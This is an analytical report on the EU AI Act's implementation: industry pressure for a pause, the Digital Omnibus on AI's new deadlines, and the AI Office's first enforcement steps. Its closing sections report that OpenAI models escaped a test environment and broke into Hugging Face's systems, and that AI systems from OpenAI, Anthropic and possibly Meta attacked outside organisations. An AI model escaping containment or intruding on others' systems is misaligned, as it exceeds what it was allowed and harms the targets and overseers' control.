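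Standerski suggested bridging the gap with an informal agreement that the Commission would not take EU countries to court for failing to apply the law. This would have done little for model providers, because the AI Office supervises them. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's own discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

Ulf Kristersson of Sweden was the first head of government to ask for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He planned to raise it with other EU leaders at their summit in the last week of June. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported that he told the Swedish parliament it was "confusing" that the Act should come into force without common standards.

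CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, published its own appeal as the summit opened on 26 June. It asked EU leaders to instruct the Commission to postpone the Act, explicitly including the GPAI rules due in August, until all the missing elements were in place. This delay would have been open-ended, because companies could have kept arguing about whether the last missing guideline was good enough.

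Kristersson's stand also prompted Johannes Schildt, a Swedish health technology founder, to write a letter that close to 30 founders, investors and executives signed, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). They wanted a pause until the law was clear, and cited the Code's delay. Schildt's business partner Julia Elf argued that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford the lawyers. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, feared that each country would interpret the rules differently. That worry is reasonable for high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but much less so for GPAI models, which have a single supervisor in Brussels.

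### The chief executives' letter

On 3 July the heads of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" in a letter organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that 46 executives had signed, including those of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The initiative's website now lists 58 names.

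The executives asked to pause the obligations on high-risk systems due in August 2026 and the obligations on GPAI models due in August 2025. They pointed out that standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still in development and that the Code for GPAI models had not appeared. They also wanted to make room for "further simplification of the new rules". This suggests that they wanted time to prepare for the Act and also expected legislators to change it during the two-year pause.

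OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign the call for a two-year pause. Most of the signatories run companies that use AI, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour, the insurer Axa and the sugar producer Südzucker. These companies had more to gain from delaying the high-risk rules than from delaying the duties on model developers. Two signatories, Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, did have those duties, and both also signed the Code. Mistral committed to the Code about a week after asking for the pause, which suggests that it could accept the original date.

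### The Commission refuses

Regnier answered at a press briefing the next day that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission could do very little about them.

By July, only four weeks remained before the GPAI duties applied, and no amendment could realistically have passed in time. In the spring, the Commission could have proposed a short law to change the dates, but it did not. Its refusal to delay in July therefore took less resolve than Regnier's words suggested.

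The Commission was, however, willing to discuss when signatories would have to implement the Code, and was considering the end of 2025. Regnier told Euronews that this would still be well before enforcement began (*Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, 2025). The closest companies came to a grace period on GPAI models was the Commission's promise to treat new signatories as acting in good faith, which did not change the legal duties or the date they took effect.

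There was still a year, however, to change the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen had said in an interview that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay them, depending on the standards. She had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. A journalist at the briefing asked Regnier to confirm this and pointed out that the standards were not expected until summer 2026. Regnier said that "the standards will be ready when they will be ready" and would not give a date.

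If Virkkunen meant her condition literally, it practically guaranteed a delay. For the high-risk rules to start in August 2026, the standards had to be ready by August 2025, and they were not. If the standards were ready in summer 2026, with a year to apply them, the rules could not start before summer 2027. Virkkunen repeated the condition in November, telling Kroet that standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase".

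### The case against delay

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that a delay was necessary. The signatories believed that the Commission's first omnibus had weakened the substance of the sustainability rules, and they feared that "targeted" changes to the AI Act would grow in the same way.

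They also wrote that companies were "mainly responsible" for the late standards that industry was complaining about. The letter offers no direct evidence for this, and standards take years to write even when everybody wants them. But Standerski had pointed to a risk that exists whatever caused the first delay. If the deadline moves whenever the standards are late, the companies helping to write them have less reason to hurry. He also saw a weakness in a fixed postponement, since six months might pass without any progress.

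Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a delay would serve companies that wanted less regulation altogether, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found some delay acceptable but worried that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". Kai Zenner, who heads the office of the German member Axel Voss, had more sympathy with the companies' complaint. He recalled that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But he thought giving in to "just a little bit of opposition" would do more damage than imperfect rules.

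Business groups had asked for a pause to gain legal certainty, but their campaign temporarily reduced it. This also hurt companies that had started early. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, noted that many organisations were already building programmes to manage their AI systems. They could not plan well without knowing the date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, described companies as in "regulatory limbo" that summer, with no decision expected before September.

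### Trade talks and Draghi's speech

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August, while the US government continued to use trade to press the EU over its technology rules. The two sides had agreed the outline of a tariff deal in July but disagreed over how their joint statement should describe digital rules. The US wanted to leave room for concessions on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025).

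The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) of 21 August commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". In it, the EU made promises about laws that the US disliked, including flexibility on its carbon border levy and changes to its rules on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, but the statement does not mention the AI Act.

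Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the EU had kept its digital laws out of the talks. Brussels Signal (2025) cautioned that the phrase about trade barriers was vague enough for US officials to challenge the AI Act later. Trump soon threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to simplify its rules, but the joint statement did not oblige it to delay the Act.

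Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, became the campaign's most prominent European supporter, though he backed a narrower pause. The Commission had taken up many ideas from his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, and the chief executives had cited him in their letter. In a speech on 16 September, he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and said the Commission should pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He did not mention the missing standards, so finishing them would not have met his objection. He also wanted regulators to judge AI after release, by its demonstrated risks, whereas the high-risk rules require companies to assess a product before selling it.

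Six weeks after the GPAI rules began, Draghi described them as working reasonably well. He said that the codes of practice "signed by most major developers" and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities, and he did not ask for a pause on GPAI models. Several news reports described his narrower request as a pause of the AI Act, which made it sound like the demand of the chief executives, who had wanted to postpone the GPAI rules for two years.

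### The high-risk question stays open

On 22 September Yvo Volman, a director at the Commission, told members of the European Parliament that "an overall moratorium" was not on the table, which left room for a partial one (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). A day later Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay as long as the standards were ready and national authorities were in place. But the Commission was considering whether to propose one in November or December. These conflicting signals fit Zenner's description of the Commission in June as "heavily divided".

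By October the governments that wanted a pause were concentrating on high-risk systems. Danish digital minister Caroline Stage Olsen, whose country had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, told Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that companies lacked the guidelines and standards they needed. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she asked, and blamed the authorities. This overstated the legal problem, since Regnier had explained in April that companies could comply without standards, but it was a fair complaint about the cost of doing so. Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the Act.

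At a CDT Europe round table in September, some governments said that any pause in the rules for high-risk systems should be limited and targeted. CDT Europe warned of a "vicious circle" in which the prospect of a delay led countries to put off appointing their supervisory authorities. Those countries would then be less ready when the rules were due and have another reason to ask for more time.

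## The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules. Its spokesperson had ruled out any pause four and a half months earlier. Parliament and the Council changed much of the proposal, added a ban on "nudifier" apps, and turned it into law in July 2026. Companies got 12 to 16 more months to comply with the high-risk rules but no extra time for the rules on GPAI models.

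### What the Commission proposed

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the rules would instead start after the Commission decided that companies had adequate tools for complying, six months later for sensitive uses and 12 months later for products. If the Commission made no decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

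A conditional delay like this, which Poland had raised in June, can reward slow work on the standards. The Commission reduced that risk by setting final dates and by keeping the decision for itself, which would have let it accept its own guidelines as adequate even if the standards were unfinished.

However, companies could not tell when the rules would start. The Irish law firm William Fry pointed out in its guide *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, or even whether the omnibus would pass. It advised clients to carry on preparing.

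The Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. That duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by that date until 2 February 2027 to comply, with no extra time for newer ones. Developers of chatbots and image generators stood to benefit directly from this grace period, whereas the high-risk delay mainly helped companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes.

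Small and medium-sized companies already had lower limits on fines and some lighter paperwork. The Commission wanted to extend much of this relief to "small mid-caps", roughly companies with 250 to 749 employees. For example, the usual limit on fines for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the limit would be the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

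The AI Office would become solely responsible for AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same developer, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, for instance, would come under the AI Office because OpenAI makes both the app and the model. National authorities would still supervise a tutoring app that another company had built on an OpenAI model. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission.

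Two other changes would have removed duties. Companies would no longer have had to make sure their staff understood AI well enough; the Commission and national governments would only have encouraged them to. A company that judged its system exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system did only preparatory work, would no longer have had to enter it in a public EU database. The company would still have had to document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

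### The rules on general-purpose models

Neither the Commission nor the legislators changed the dates for GPAI models, which are set in Article 113, the Act's timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the omnibus, rewrites that article's points on banned practices and high-risk systems but keeps the point that started the GPAI duties on 2 August 2025. It also keeps the general starting date, which governs fines on GPAI providers, and the deadline for older models. The legislators did not amend Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties.

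They did amend Article 56, on codes of practice, to remove the Commission's power to make a code valid throughout the EU by approving it. They said formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not confer a presumption of conformity.

The Commission had proposed this change itself, but it drafted the amendment badly. It described the power as removed in its explanatory notes, but its proposed wording replaced only the first part of the paragraph and, read literally, would have left the power in place in the second. Parliament and the Council replaced the whole paragraph. Removing the power gave Meta and other companies outside the Code some security, although the Commission had never used it.

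Another amendment adds slightly to the work of model developers. Article 25 now expressly lists AI models among the components whose suppliers must make a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The legislators also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, so a developer whose model is used in hiring software has until December 2027 to prepare.

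### The leaked draft

Drafts of the proposal reached the press in early November. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), relaying a Financial Times story, reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act under intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government.

Readers of the draft found less in it than that suggests. The headline of Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published on 10 November, said there was no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. *LEAKED* (2025), a summary published the same day by the law firm CMS, lists only one delay: a one-year grace period for marking AI-generated content, with fines from 2 August 2027. It does not mention the high-risk dates or the change to Article 56, though such a short summary could easily have left out the Article 56 change.

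The Commission seems to have added its largest concession, the delay to the high-risk rules, in the last days before publication, or to have kept it out of the leaked version. The decision may not have been sudden, because the Commission had been considering such a delay since at least September. Between the leak and publication, it cut the grace period for marking from a year to six months.

### From proposal to law

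The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Their negotiators were expected to reach a deal in late April. They missed that date because they disagreed over Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They disputed how far AI inside products such as machinery should fall under the Act as well as under the laws for those products.

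They reached a political agreement in the early hours of 7 May. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament's two responsible committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

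The full Parliament voted 423 to 57 in favour on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows how the vote divided.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
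| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (right-wing) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Members outside any group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Left was the only group that voted mostly against the law. Most Social Democrats and Greens supported it, so they probably did not see it as a simple surrender to industry. But the law also included the nudifier ban, and they may have supported it without liking the delay. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, and the record does not give their reasons.

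Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the law because it went through several stages within six weeks. According to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the regulation was signed on 8 July, the date it bears. The EU published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

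### The new deadlines

| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative AI already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
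| Ban on nudifier apps | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Fines on GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Duties on GPAI models from before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | No change |

The European Parliament and the Council dropped the link between the high-risk rules and the standards. Instead, they fixed the dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, and fixed dates are easier to plan for than a decision that might come at any time.

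The final law's fixed dates can also mean a longer wait. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* noted that the committee writing the standards might not finish them before December 2026. If it had finished that month and the Commission had immediately declared the compliance tools adequate, the proposal would have applied the rules for sensitive uses in June 2027 and those for products in December 2027. Under the final law, they start in December 2027 and August 2028. But companies cannot argue in 2027 that the rules should wait because a guideline is missing.

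Some systems will escape the high-risk rules for much longer. A system on the market before the starting date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The legislators accepted the Commission's clarification that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

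The postponement therefore also widened the exemption, which can now cover every system that went on sale in the additional 16 months. How many systems benefit will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI software often, so the exemption is probably more useful for a medical device with a fixed design than for a program that its developer improves every month.

Governments also gave themselves more time. The Act requires each EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies can develop and test AI under official supervision before selling it. The legislators moved the deadline for setting these up from August 2026 to August 2027, a change the Commission had not proposed.

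### What Parliament and the Council added

The main addition, the nudifier ban, restricts AI companies instead of easing their obligations. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026) links the ban to the scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot.

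A company may not sell a system meant for this purpose, or a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. For example, a developer without effective filters would break the law if users could upload a holiday photograph, ask for the clothes to be removed and regularly succeed. State-of-the-art filters would probably keep a developer within the law even if somebody got around them by modifying the software extensively, but the developer would have to respond to reports of misuse. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material.

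Manufacturers gained more from Parliament and the Council than from the Commission. The legislators removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where an existing law already protects people equally well, so that companies need not meet both sets of requirements.

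The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which often determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger somebody. For example, software that adjusts a lift's speed to save electricity would fall outside the rules unless a fault in it could make the lift drop.

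The legislators wrote the AI Office's powers over AI systems into the law, although the Commission had wanted to settle them later in an implementing act. The Office may inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, demand access to its AI systems and accept binding promises to change. It may also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that does not cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is almost €14 million a day.

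The proposal had covered only cases where the same provider made both the model and the product. Parliament and the Council extended it to separate companies within one group, so a developer can't avoid the AI Office by having one subsidiary provide the model and another the app. But the final law leaves several areas to national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and AI systems that banks or police forces provide.

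### What they refused

The legislators kept weaker versions of both duties that the Commission had wanted to abolish. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but with less information than before. Registration matters because outsiders can't easily discover a wrong claim of exemption if they don't know that the system exists.

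Model developers and others lost part of the extra time for marking. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the negotiators moved the end of the grace period two months earlier, to 2 December 2026. The period shrank from 12 months in the leaked draft to four in the final law.

The legislators were also stricter about sensitive personal data, such as information on health or ethnic origin. The Commission wanted to let companies process it when "necessary" to detect and correct bias, but the final text allows this only when "strictly necessary". Small mid-caps got the lower limits on fines for most offences but not for banned practices, so a mid-sized company that sells a nudifier app faces the same limit as a large one.

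### Five requests from industry

Two of the appeals from the summer of 2025 are specific enough to compare with the result. One came from the trade association CCIA Europe, and the other was the chief executives' letter, whose signers included the head of Mistral, a company that signed the Code.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe: postpone the high-risk rules until all the missing elements are in place | Partly granted: tied to compliance tools, but only up to a final date | Partly granted: later dates, which apply even if tools are missing |
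| CCIA Europe: postpone the GPAI rules on the same terms | Refused | Refused |
| Chief executives: pause the high-risk rules for two years | Partly granted: up to 16 months, or 12 for products | Partly granted: 16 months, or 12 for products |
| Chief executives: pause the GPAI duties for two years | Refused | Refused |
| Chief executives: simplify the rules further | Partly granted: mostly less paperwork and fewer duties | Partly granted: more relief for manufacturers, less on training and registration |

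Both groups won concessions on high-risk systems but none on GPAI models. Mistral's customers, for example, got more time to comply if they used its models for hiring or lending, but Mistral itself still had all the duties it had asked the EU to suspend.

Timing explains part of this. By November 2025 the GPAI duties had applied for more than three months, the Code existed, and most large developers had signed it, so the argument about missing tools no longer held. But the Commission could not fine GPAI providers for another nine months. It could have proposed postponing that power in the same omnibus, which would have come into force just in time. It did not, which suggests that timing was not the only obstacle. A proposal to delay GPAI enforcement would also have had little visible support in the Council, where talk of a pause had narrowed to high-risk systems.

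The partial successes are also weak evidence of influence. Industry asked for a delay to the high-risk rules and got one, but Czechia, Denmark and other governments had also asked for a delay, and the standards were late. The clearest sign of a business request in the proposal was the link between the delay and compliance tools, a request Poland had passed on to ministers. Parliament and the Council removed that link.

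### Criticism from both sides

Press coverage mostly described the proposal as a victory for large technology companies. The headline of Mukherjee and Meijer's (2025) Reuters report attributed the delay to "Big Tech pushback", and The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) had described the draft in similar terms. Reuters had also relayed that the EU was "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. This shows that the two sides discussed the law, but not which changes resulted.

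More direct evidence comes from the German AI association KI Bundesverband. Robert Kilian, a board member, welcomed the proposal on the day it appeared and said it contained many of the changes the association had called for in its studies that year (*Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen*, 2025). The association has an interest in telling its members that it succeeded, but the claim is plausible, since companies had asked for later deadlines and less paperwork.

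The emphasis on Big Tech is less convincing. The largest American developers gained a short grace period for marking, a single supervisor for many of their products, and the end of the Commission's power to extend the Code. They did not get what CCIA Europe had asked for on GPAI models. The longest delays went to companies that sell AI for sensitive uses and to manufacturers, many of them European. Large technology companies also sell AI for sensitive uses, but they did not benefit most.

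The Commission argued that it was solving practical problems without lowering protection. The standards were late, many countries had not appointed their supervisory authorities, and applying the rules on time would have raised costs. It estimated that the omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million. It also pointed to its consultations, which drew 718 responses in the spring of 2025 and 513 in the autumn.

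The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new law. It described its amendments as technical and wrote that there were no options that "could meaningfully be tested and compared". Within months, Parliament and the Council chose an alternative that used fixed dates. Comparing the two approaches would have shown how much longer the public might have to wait for the rules to apply under each.

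Its claim about fundamental rights is also too strong, because the requirements for high-risk systems don't protect anyone until they apply. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on these rights because the requirements themselves stayed the same. If a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant can use existing laws on discrimination and data protection but can't rely on the Act's requirements for good training data and human oversight. Later applicants may also be unable to rely on them if the program was on sale before December 2027 and has not changed much since.

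Critics who thought the Act too strict were also disappointed. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. Before the negotiations ended, Koch and Weck had argued in *Reform der Regulierung für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und digitale Souveränität* (2026) that step-by-step changes like those in the omnibus were not enough and that the EU needed a new approach to digital regulation. In *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025), the German digital business association BVDW welcomed much of the proposal but said it was inconsistent on central points and would create new legal uncertainty.

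Raposo's word "cosmetic" understates what manufacturers gained, since machinery makers now deal mainly with their own sector's law. But it is largely accurate for a company that sells hiring software, which must meet the same main requirements 16 months later than planned.

Whether that is a failure depends on what was wrong with the Act. More time is a sensible remedy if the problem was that companies had to comply before the standards were ready, provided the standards arrive. But if the requirements themselves are too heavy, as Raposo believes and Draghi suggested in September 2025, they will be just as heavy in December 2027. Because the new dates are fixed, the Commission also can't extend the delay on its own. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or persuade the EU to pass another law.

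## Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for GPAI models, so the Commission gained its powers over their providers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. By early December it was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine against any provider.

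### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to talk to companies before using its formal powers, which are for cases where talks are not enough. Since 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the first tool of choice and says this does not change in August 2026.

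| Power | What it involves | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Technical documentation, Model Reports and answers to questions | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Tests by the Office or independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code | None |
| Order changes (Article 93) | The provider must meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk | None |
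| Restrict a model (Article 93) | The provider must limit its availability, withdraw it or recall it | None |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives an example of how one enforcement step can lead to the next. If the AI Office suspects that a company tests dangerous models on computers poorly isolated from the internet, it first asks for the company's security plans and test records. The Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it, formally alerts it to a systemic risk.

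Before ordering any changes, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers, for example, to isolate its test computers. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets companies settle without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement may fix the problem sooner, but it leaves other companies unsure what the law requires.

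Refusing a request for information, the first step in enforcement, can by itself lead to a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euractiv describes an intermediate stage in which the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### The staff behind the powers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cited a Commission official as saying that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The 36-person unit is probably the AI safety team, counted at a different time.

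The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, but these may not help much with GPAI models. The number matches the Commission's earlier estimate for the Office's new work on AI systems under the omnibus (53 staff, less 15 from elsewhere in the Commission), so the posts are probably for supervising products such as chatbots.

A team of 36 people could closely follow the few companies that develop models with systemic risk if it did little else. For this reason, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants the Office to concentrate on those companies. She told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

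Testing the models is harder than reading about them, because few people outside the companies are qualified to do it. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. The Commission can get some outside help from the Scientific Panel, which had 60 members and had recently met for the first time, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, whose work includes model testing.

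### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Virkkunen confirmed them to Euractiv on 26 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the date as 29 August. Euractiv had already published its interview by then, so the requests must have been sent earlier.

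The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how a company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives to external evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The first subject is a legal duty under Article 55, but the second and third are closer to the Code than to the Act. The Office was therefore asking about practices that the companies had disputed during the drafting. But asking about outside testing does not mean that the Office considers such testing compulsory for everyone.

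Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Office had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others as recipients of the safety requests, but it seems to have merged these with the copyright requests, and it gives no source for the names.

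The names of two recipients became public in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

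These may have been new requests or the ones from August. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, the same subjects she had described to Euractiv. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have been among the first recipients.

### Whether signing made a difference

The European Commission had promised signatories increased trust and warned other providers to expect more requests for information. Christoph thought that visibly unequal treatment would give companies such as Meta a reason to sign.

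Little of the enforcement has been visible to outsiders so far. The press has reliably identified only two recipients of the Office's requests, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both signed the whole Code. The Office chose the recipients of its copyright requests based on what they had failed to publish or answer, apparently regardless of whether they had signed. More companies received those requests than had signed the Copyright chapter, so some recipients must have been non-signatories. Signatories probably received them too, since several had released models without a training summary.

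OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention because of their incidents, so their treatment does not show how the AI Office would have handled a non-signatory in the same position. Meta, which refused the Code, might provide that comparison if Huxiu is right that Meta's Muse Spark also broke into an outside system during an evaluation. But nobody outside Meta and the AI Office knows whether the Office questioned Meta about it.

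Signing may still have brought benefits outsiders can't observe, such as shorter questionnaires, more patience with late answers, or no formal request because the Office was already in close contact with the signatory.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and an unreleased model. The incident was the first public test of the Code's reporting rules, which gave OpenAI, as a signatory, five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

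According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. If OpenAI learned of their role on 16 July, its report was due by 21 July, or sooner if it knew earlier.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The official's statement gives no date, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI may have told the Commission before Hugging Face's announcement, or only before its own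 disclosure five days later.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If the official was right, Benifei was wrong about what the Commission knew, but members of Parliament and the public did learn of the break-in from the companies. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also complained of Europe's "silence".

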